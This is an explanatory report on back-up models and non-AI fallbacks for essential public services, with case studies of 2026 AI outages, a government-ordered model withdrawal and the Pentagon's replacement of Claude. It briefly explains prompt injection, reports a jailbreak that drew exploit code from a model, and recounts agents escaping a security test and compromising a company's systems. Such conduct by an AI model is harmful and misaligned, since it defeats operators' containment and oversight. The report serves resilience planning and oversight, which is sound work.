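# Trusted back-up models and non-AI fallbacks for essential government and critical-infrastructure functions

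## What a fallback is and which AI failures it guards against

A fallback is any means of continuing an essential service when the usual system has failed or become unsafe to use. Examples include a hospital's diesel generator and the paper chart that nurses fill in when the records system goes down. Governments, utilities, hospitals and banks now use AI models for part of their essential work. These programs learn from large amounts of data how to sort, predict or write, and they can fail in some ways that a generator or a paper chart cannot.

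An essential function is a service whose interruption soon endangers lives, safety, income or public order, such as emergency dispatch, clean water or benefit payments. The primary system is the AI model, or the larger system around it, that normally does the work. A back-up model is a second AI model kept ready to replace it. A back-up model is trusted only if there is evidence that it lacks the particular fault people fear in the primary one. Being older, cheaper or made by someone else is not evidence of that. A non-AI fallback is a rule-based program, a physical control or a human procedure that works without any AI model. The switch-over is the move from the primary system to the fallback, including the decision to switch.

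US law has long had a concept close to that of an essential function. A 2001 statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate the country. *National Critical Functions*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the broader phrase "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". The broader wording matters for AI because it includes a service that is still running but working incorrectly.

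A fallback seldom matches the system it replaces, so an organisation has to decide in advance the minimum level of service it will accept. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, proposes a duty to sustain a defined minimum, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping the water on. Older rules already limit how long a service may be interrupted. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US standards agency NIST, tells planners to set a "maximum tolerable downtime" for each process. Functions that federal agencies must maintain in an emergency have to resume within twelve hours, and the alternate site must be able to sustain them for up to thirty days. British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they may allow to an important service. *The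 AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime misses the typical AI failure, and that firms should also write down how wrong a model may become before they treat it as failed.

### Five ways to lose a model

The simplest failure is an outage, in which the model stops responding. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services got errors over a span of nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) reported that the cause was network maintenance that went wrong at an infrastructure provider. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the provider's automated protections against traffic floods then caused a second wave of disruption, which lasted until about 2:26 p.m. An office that stopped using its fallback at the first sign of recovery would have had to switch to it again.

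When a model is withdrawn, it still works but users lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July. A fallback designed for a seven-hour outage would have had to last almost three weeks. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a bank's help desk where an assistant is halfway through checking a customer's identity when the model behind it becomes unavailable.

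Silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, is harder to plan for. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a lender that moves into a new customer segment. The model scores every application promptly and availability monitoring shows no problem, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new applicants. To catch this, the lender has to monitor the mix of incoming applications and check scores against what borrowers later do.

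Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its programming tool, between 4 March and 16 April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users noticed a drop in quality, but the company's own tests did not at first reproduce it, and the bug had already passed human review, automated review and several layers of testing. The last fix came on 20 April. The API through which other firms' software calls Anthropic's models was unaffected, so the case applies to essential functions only as a warning that such problems can be hard to detect. A benefits office that rents a model through an API can see far less than Anthropic, which could see everything inside its own product, and Shelby notes that the version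 behind an API may change without notice.

Tampering means that an attacker has altered the model, its data or its instructions. In prompt injection, which requires no break-in, the attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the model will read as part of its work. Tampering can look like degradation from the outside, but the attacker chooses when the failure happens and which cases it affects, and may also attack the fallback.

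Finally, a model can itself behave harmfully, without an attacker or a broken part. According to Perez, in July 2026 some twelve hundred OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) got out of a security test that was meant to isolate them from one another, and about seven hundred of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such cases, the fallback must also let operators stop the model without losing the service it supports. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a safety constraint that a deployment must not create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. A hospital that cannot work without its model has created such a dependency. A spare copy of the same model is useful in an outage but does not help here, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes,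 additional instances of a hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt.

Outages and withdrawals are obvious when they happen. In the other three cases the system still responds, so somebody has to decide, on incomplete evidence, to take it out of service. This is why the definition of switch-over includes the decision.

### Five things that can take over

An earlier version of the same model is usually the easiest substitute, since most of the instructions and connections carry over. Another developer's model takes more preparation, because staff must rewrite and retest the instructions. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its answers), so an organisation can run it on its own computers, where no provider can switch it off. A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote, such as "if the applicant reports no income, mark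 the claim urgent". People can also do the work with phones and paper, which is slow, but they can deal with a case that no rule anticipated.

The table shows which of the five failures each fallback guards against. Its entries are based on how each fallback works rather than on measured failure rates, and they assume the fallback has been kept ready.

| Fallback | Outage | Withdrawal | Silent degradation | Tampering | Harmful behaviour | Service it can sustain |
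|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same model | Seldom, if it shares servers | If the order or retirement spares it | If the fault came with the newer version | If the attacker reached only the newer version | Doubtful: similar training | Close to full |
| Another developer's model | Usually | Usually | If the inputs have not shifted | Partly: hidden instructions may work on both | Unknown without tests | Close to full, after preparation |
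| Open-weight model run in-house | Yes, while the organisation's own computers work | Yes, unless the law forbids its use | If the inputs have not shifted | Partly: the downloaded file may itself be unsafe | Unknown without tests | Depends on the hardware in the building |
| Rule-based program | Yes, on separate computers | Yes | Yes, while the rules are current | Mostly: an intruder could still edit it | Yes, if the AI cannot alter it | Simple cases |
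| People with phones and paper | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they are in practice | Yes, if their records are clean | Yes, if they can cut the model off | A fraction of the volume |

The 2026 incidents confirm the weaknesses of using an earlier version as a fallback. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that Anthropic confirmed simultaneous errors on Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 during an outage on 3 September. All the Claude Code changes affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so switching between them inside the tool would not have avoided the fault. The June directive, however, named only two models, and an office with an older Claude model in reserve could have kept working.

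No fallback in the table guards against every failure and also maintains full service. This limit comes from how fallbacks work rather than from what is currently on the market. A back-up model can take the whole load because it does the same work in much the same way, from the same inputs and on the same sort of machines, but these similarities also let one fault affect both models. People and hand-written rules avoid most of these faults because they work differently, but that difference also makes them slow or limited in scope. Organisations that need both high volume and independence from the main model's faults therefore need more than one fallback, typically a back-up model for the common failures and something without AI for the rest.

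### When the fallback fails too

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables the primary system and its fallback together. Two water pumps on one power line give no protection against a power cut. Similarly, an AI system and its fallback may depend on the same data centre or login system, and two models may read the same poisoned document or have acquired the same flaw in training. Where such a link exists, the primary and fallback will fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

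On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all went down during the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. SpaceX apologised to its "compute partners" for a failure at its Memphis data centre, and Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, so shared hardware is one possible cause. Another, which ITPro mentions as speculation, is that people locked out of Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT in large numbers. OpenAI blamed its own routing error, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence. The effect on customers was the same either way, and Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a university service-status page, listed trouble with OpenAI and then with Claude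 as well.

The crowding theory is unproven but deserves attention, because NIST described the same problem with alternate computing sites in 2010. Several organisations may contract for one site, which may be unable to hold them all if a single disaster strikes enough of them. A contract for another developer's model carries the same risk unless it reserves capacity.

### Running, ready or stored

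Fallbacks also differ in readiness, which NIST uses to grade alternate sites. A mirrored site duplicates the main one in real time, which gives nearly unbroken availability but costs the most. A hot site has its equipment and staff in place, a warm site has part of the equipment, and a cold site has little more than space, power and air conditioning. *IS 0390 DR Key Concepts Definitions*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a warm site as generally able to sustain critical processes but lacking the capacity to activate everything, which is close to minimum service.

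These grades describe buildings, but they also apply to back-up models and manual fallbacks. A back-up model can run all the time on the same cases as the primary system. This costs the most, but unlike a mirrored building, it gives staff an early sign of silent degradation when the two models start to disagree. A model already loaded on reserved machines can take over in minutes once somebody decides to use it. A model kept only as a stored file costs almost nothing until the organisation needs it, but staff must then find suitable processors, reconnect the model to its records and check that it still works. Similarly, an organisation can have a team that handles some cases by hand every week, a team that has only practised doing so, or written instructions that nobody has practised.

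### A hypothetical benefits office

Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims each working day and uses an AI model to sort them into urgent, routine and incomplete. If the model becomes unavailable, staff can sort only 1,500 claims a day by hand, so the backlog grows by 8,500 each working day.

| Working days without the model | Claims waiting | Wait for a new claim, taken in order of arrival |
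|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,500 | about 6 working days |
| 5 | 42,500 | about 28 working days |
| 10 | 85,000 | about 57 working days |
| 20 | 170,000 | about 113 working days |

The office should sort the most urgent claims first rather than follow order of arrival. Suppose it has committed in advance to a minimum service of sorting every claim from a person with no other income on the day it arrives. If 12 percent of claims are of that kind, staff will have 1,200 of them to sort each day and can still sort 300 others. The total backlog will grow just as fast as before, but people with no other income won't have to wait in it.

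Without the model, staff have to find the urgent claims themselves. If a quick look at a claim takes a tenth of the effort of sorting it, looking at all 10,000 takes as much work as sorting 1,000. Staff can sort only 1,500 a day, so they would have time for just 500 of the 1,200 urgent claims, and the plan would fail on the first day. It works only if urgent claims can be found with little staff effort, for instance by a rule-based program that reads a box on the form. The same program might sort routine claims too. If it handled 6,000 a day, the backlog would grow by 2,500 a day and reach 25,000 after ten days instead of 85,000.

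More claims become urgent as the backlog grows, because people who are waiting run out of savings. If 1 percent of the backlog turns urgent each day, then after four days, with 34,000 claims waiting, there are 340 extra urgent claims a day and the staff have room for only 300. The office can no longer provide the minimum service, which it could easily provide at the start. This illustrates why NIST calls manual processing "typically acceptable for only short-term disruptions". The backlog also remains after the model returns. If the office pays for just enough capacity to sort 10,000 claims a day, the model can only keep pace with new claims, and after ten days without the model the staff need another 57 working days to clear the backlog.

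Silent degradation would be worse. If the model had missorted claims for twenty days before anybody noticed, the office would begin its switch-over with 200,000 suspect claims, which would take about 133 working days to check by hand.

### What it costs to keep one

Idle capacity is the most visible cost of a fallback. The office would need nearly seven times its current staff to match the model by hand, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Processors reserved for a back-up model pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

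A fallback's upkeep is easy to neglect. Rules fall behind the law, instructions written for one model stop suiting the next, and people forget how to do work they no longer do. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules, leaving it nothing to return to. Another firm keeps a call centre behind its AI assistant but is tempted to shrink it a little each year. A fallback that is "documented but not resourced", Shelby writes, "is not a control". He ranks AI dependencies partly by whether a firm could really revert to a simpler path.

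Testing a fallback takes staff and machines away from live work, and the public gets slower or poorer service while the fallback runs. A chart in NIST's guide compares the losses from a disruption, which rise the longer it lasts, with the cost of recovery, which falls the longer an organisation can wait. The guide looks for the best choice where the two curves cross, but the total cost may be lowest at a different point. The guide also lets planners count harm in units other than money, which a benefits office would need to do because a claimant's missed rent costs the office nothing.

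## When leading AI models became unavailable in 2026

Twice in 2026, large numbers of customers lost access to leading AI models with almost no warning. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks, while its older models kept working. On 3 September, faults at three developers overlapped for part of a morning. Several of Anthropic's older models failed along with the new ones, so customers who had switched to an older Claude model in June could not do the same in September.

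### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it went only to vetted partners who already had an earlier version, Mythos Preview. These partners belonged to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access through the programme.

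At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The restriction covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

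Customers who bought the same model through a cloud company also lost access because of the order. Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. A customer with contracts at both Anthropic and Amazon therefore lost the model from both.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic said that these organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure in the US. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put their number at more than 100. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored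 global public access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before becoming unavailable for 19 days.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened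 its own security, perhaps within weeks.

Officials and the company also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported Sacks's account and an unnamed source's claim that the White House was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. Some observers saw the order as punishment in a longer dispute, which had already led Trump to tell federal agencies in February to stop using Claude. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

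Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. The company later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases of leading models.

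This argument implies a risk for anyone who relies on a back-up model. If Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the capabilities that alarmed the department, a consistent regulator might have withdrawn them too. Customers kept their fallbacks in June because the department's order covered only two models. A broader order based on the same reasoning could have disabled the primary model and the back-up together.

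Customers could hardly have seen the order coming. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get the release paused. Neither account was of use to a customer choosing a model on 9 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order, so customers could not read it to judge what else it might cover. A Commerce Department official later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

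The order may also have been open to legal challenge. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law, and one expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Other specialists doubted that the law applied, because customers use such models remotely and the export rules do not control remote access. Even a strong legal case would have done little to keep services running, because a customer who loses a model on a Friday night needs a replacement before a court can hear the case.

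### What users could fall back on

All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Opus 4.8 was already the built-in substitute for part of Fable 5's work. Even while Fable 5 was running, the Claude chatbot passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to the older Opus 4.8 when the classifiers blocked them, and users got that model's answers.

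Public use had lasted only three days, which probably limited the damage a great deal. Few organisations can test a new model, approve it and move essential work to it that quickly. Those that had started would still have had the instructions and connections they used with an older model the week before. None of the accounts measured users' losses, so this is an inference from the dates, but it fits how organisations normally adopt software.

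The same order could have done far more harm if it had come after six months of use, because by then an office might have rewritten its instructions to suit Fable 5 and let the Opus version lapse. The benefits office in the earlier example would have lost nothing in June if it had kept a working Opus set-up. If it had needed ten working days to rebuild one, 85,000 claims would have been waiting. The order came early by chance, so planners should not count on a future one coming as early.

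Customers could also switch to another developer's model, such as GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. But the two suppliers were not fully independent, since American companies with separate data centres and staff can still answer to the same officials. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz connected this to the action against Anthropic. The request delayed the new model but did not affect existing ones, so customers still had a fallback.

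### What cyber defenders lost

The firms that used Mythos 5 to protect other people's systems had no equally capable substitute. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's classifiers blocked much of that work even before the withdrawal. Opus 4.8 remained available, but Anthropic says it was less capable at this work.

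Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos confirmed that they could still use the earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. They had lost an upgrade that was three days old. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing before the order, but then told it that it would not get access. The Next Web found it unclear how Anthropic was deciding which organisations kept the preview. For a European operator, this fallback therefore depended partly on a foreign government and partly on case-by-case decisions by a company that had not explained its criteria.

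More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, among them security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions within two days. The harm they feared is harder to see than an outage in a dispatch system, which callers notice at once. If a power company's security team finds fewer flaws for two weeks, the electricity stays on, and the loss matters only if an attacker finds one of the missed flaws first. This makes it hard to set a maximum tolerable downtime for this kind of work, even though essential functions depend on it.

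Even the approved organisations had to wait after 26 June while Anthropic restored their access. On 30 June the company was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

### Returning to a changed model

Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned on 1 July after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also more often flagged harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Opus 4.8 then answered. An organisation that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days could not assume that those results still held.

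Access also returned unevenly. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore the models there. Some subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed to buy credits. Staff on a standard business plan had no access unless their employer had turned on credits. An office that shut down its fallback as soon as it read that Fable 5 was back might have left some employees without access, so it should have kept Opus 4.8 running until it had checked both the model and its own accounts.

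### The September outages

Several of Anthropic's Claude models began producing errors at about 9:23 a.m. Eastern time on 3 September, and xAI's Grok followed at 9:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI reported problems from 10:43. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026), which draws on the companies' incident records, reports that Grok was down longest, for three hours and 37 minutes, and that all three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m.

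Ticong calculated that all three services were in trouble together for 93 minutes, but the period without any of them may have been shorter. OpenAI said it fixed its fault within about an hour, according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*, so the 93 minutes probably include time when OpenAI was watching the service recover. The failures were also partial. OpenAI said only some users lost ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and Anthropic reported higher error rates rather than a complete stop. The 340,000 reports in the headline are complaints about ChatGPT to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, so they indicate how many people noticed the problem but not what work stopped.

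The outages involved OpenAI's routing error, the failure in Memphis and what Anthropic called only an infrastructure problem. Journalists also looked for a fault in the underlying cloud and network services. According to CircleID, Microsoft's cloud, Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incident when Ars Technica checked them. This makes a failure at one of those three less likely but does not rule out a shared dependency that no public status page covers, such as rented data-centre capacity. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others', which is equally consistent with the crowding theory and with coincidence.

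### Whether a second supplier helped

How much a back-up model helped depended on which supplier the customer had chosen. A Claude customer with Grok as a back-up would have had about seven minutes before Grok failed too. A Claude customer with OpenAI as a back-up could have worked normally for about 80 minutes, then lost the back-up as well and waited perhaps an hour for it to return. An OpenAI customer who switched to Claude or Grok at 10:43 would have found both already having problems.

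Google's Gemini was probably the best back-up that morning. Notebookcheck reported early on that the Gemini models seemed unaffected. Some users later complained of errors, but Google never confirmed a general outage, and its cloud service history showed none. Google reported a problem with newly created API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to reach a model. A customer who had set up Gemini months before would have had a good chance of using it, but one who signed up that morning might have run into the fault.

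Products that combine several suppliers' models gave less protection than customers might expect. The programming tool Cursor had trouble because Grok and Claude did. Its users could choose models from several developers, but they relied on Cursor to route their work around the broken ones.

Anthropic's models also failed unevenly. The affected models included Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and the newest releases, but Haiku, the company's cheapest model, seemed to keep working. Most of the affected models recovered before the most advanced ones. If simple claims need only a small model, an office could have sent those to Haiku and held the rest. But it would have had to test Haiku on that work beforehand, and it could not have known that morning whether Haiku would stay available.

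The table compares the two events, using the scope of the order for June and the reports of that day for September.

| Fallback for a Claude customer | June withdrawal | 3 September outages |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Available | Affected |
| Claude Haiku | Available | Seemed to work |
| The same model through Amazon's cloud | Withdrawn as well | Unclear: Amazon reported no major fault |
| OpenAI's models | Available, with the newest restricted | Available for about 80 minutes, then affected |
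| xAI's Grok | Outside the order | Affected within minutes |
| Google's Gemini | Outside the order | Probably available with an existing account |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Outside the order | Independent of all three failures |

A second supplier also helps only if the customer's software can reach it. Ticong notes that an application tied to one company's API will not switch automatically unless engineers have set this up in advance. She recommends temporarily removing the primary model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the same task on the back-up without requesting new access, rewriting instructions or waiting for engineers. Such a drill can expose a missing password or an incompatible data format before a real outage.

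An office also needs good information to decide when to switch. Duke OIT added Claude to its notice about OpenAI at 11:29 a.m., two hours after Claude's errors had begun. Anyone at the university who lost ChatGPT at 10:43 and relied on that notice could have spent three-quarters of an hour moving work to a model that was also failing. An office that sends its own test request to each back-up every few minutes would learn of a failure sooner.

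### Whether the replacement was good enough

Both events tested whether some model would answer, but a fallback also has to do the work correctly. The move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June was easy because the older model was still available, but accounts of the withdrawal do not measure how many more mistakes Opus 4.8 made on the same work. Anthropic's tests on the Amazon report cover a handful of vulnerabilities that it considered simple, and do not show how well a model would handle a hospital's or benefits office's cases. Ticong's drill has the same limit unless staff also check the answers, because a back-up could process every claim and sort them all wrongly.

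The June order also shows that an available back-up may not be a trusted one. The department was alarmed that someone could get Fable 5 to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could do the same things to the same software. The company argued that this proved Fable 5 was no more dangerous than models already in use, and it may well be right. But for anyone who shared the government's fear, it also meant that customers had spent 19 days on a replacement with the same fault.

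## Replacing Claude in the US Defense Department

The customers who lost Fable 5 in June could return to a model they had used the week before. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a harder job when it decided in February 2026 to stop using any Anthropic products. No older Claude model could serve as its fallback, so it had to move its work to other developers' models. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 March that some of that work ran on classified networks, where Claude had until recently been the only authorised AI model. On 5 October, 220 days after the first order, an official announced that the department had stopped using Claude.

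### What Claude did and where it ran

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic made it available for information classified up to "secret" on a platform run by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. According to Scientific American, Claude was the first large language model publicly known to operate inside classified systems. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, again through other companies' platforms.

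The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude gained the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified work, and in July the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

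The department's best-known use of Claude was in Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, and they passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to the BBC's sources in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also used Claude to write one-page briefs for their superiors. CBS News reported that the department's removal memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, but this does not establish that Claude ran in each of them.

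Google, an early partner in Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military AI work, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The department therefore knew years before the Claude dispute that a developer might object to what the military did with its technology.

### The order to stop

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without limits.

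On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The deadline then moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo in early March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a nearly identical memo of 2 April that restarted the 180 days, making the new deadline 29 September. The later memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

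Civilian agencies acted much faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service the same day, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that depended on Claude for an essential function would have needed to do this before the order.

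Government lawyers later described the civilian agencies as "choosing amongst optional AI models". If that is accurate, most of them could do without Claude for a while. The National Nuclear Security Administration complied by telling its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, but a service that has to continue cannot pause. GSA announced on 3 April that it was restoring Claude after a judge temporarily blocked the directives, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. An agency that had moved its work off Claude in March then had to decide whether to move it back.

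### The steps of a replacement

The first task was to find every place where the department and its contractors used Claude. Some contractors' products call Claude while they run, and others contain only code that Claude helped write. That code keeps working after access ends, so whoever compiles the inventory has to decide whether to include it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses.

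Some uses of Claude may not be on any list. In October, Wired alleged that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network, where it ran for about two months. Accenture replied that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. If the allegation is true, a search of contracts and purchase records would not have found that account.

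Any replacement for Claude then needed approval for the same networks. By the time the dispute came to a head, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for unclassified military systems, but Scientific American reported that their tools were not yet running on classified networks. In June the department was still testing all three companies' models to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

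Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people who said that Maven contained prompts and workflows its builders had created with Claude. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as substitute another model.

Staff also had to retest each task, because a model that summarises intelligence well may still be poor at identifying targets. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how evaluators test a new Claude model before the department approves it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with people's responses. A model from a new developer would need at least as much testing. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there was "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI", but neither the department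 nor Palantir has published a comparison of the models' work.

Finally, analysts had to learn how the new models behave, including which mistakes to look for. Public accounts contain almost nothing about this step.

| Step | Time made public | Cost made public |
|---|---|---|
| Find every dependency | None for the inventory alone | None |
| Approve another model for classified networks | None; testing was still under way in June | None |
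| Move data, prompts and workflows | None; Reuters could not determine it | None; Palantir's Maven-related contracts may be worth over $1 billion in total |
| Retest each task | None | None |
| Retrain staff | None | None |
| The whole removal | 180 days allowed; 220 days from first order to announced end | None |

The contract values do not help estimate the missing replacement costs. The $200 million was a ceiling on what the department might pay Anthropic, and the Maven figure covers years of work unrelated to changing models. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but that figure does not measure the cost of replacing Claude.

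### What the 220 days measure

The 220 days are a poor estimate of how long the technical work takes. Units had little reason to give up a useful tool during a war, and the later deadline let them keep it longer. The court's injunction may also have caused delay, although a separate designation remained in force. Even so, Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the time taken showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

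It is also unclear how complete the removal was. Several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" without operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the US military (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), so his company had good reason to call the change painless.

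On 20 November, CNBC asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the October announcement and leaves open whether other uses continue.

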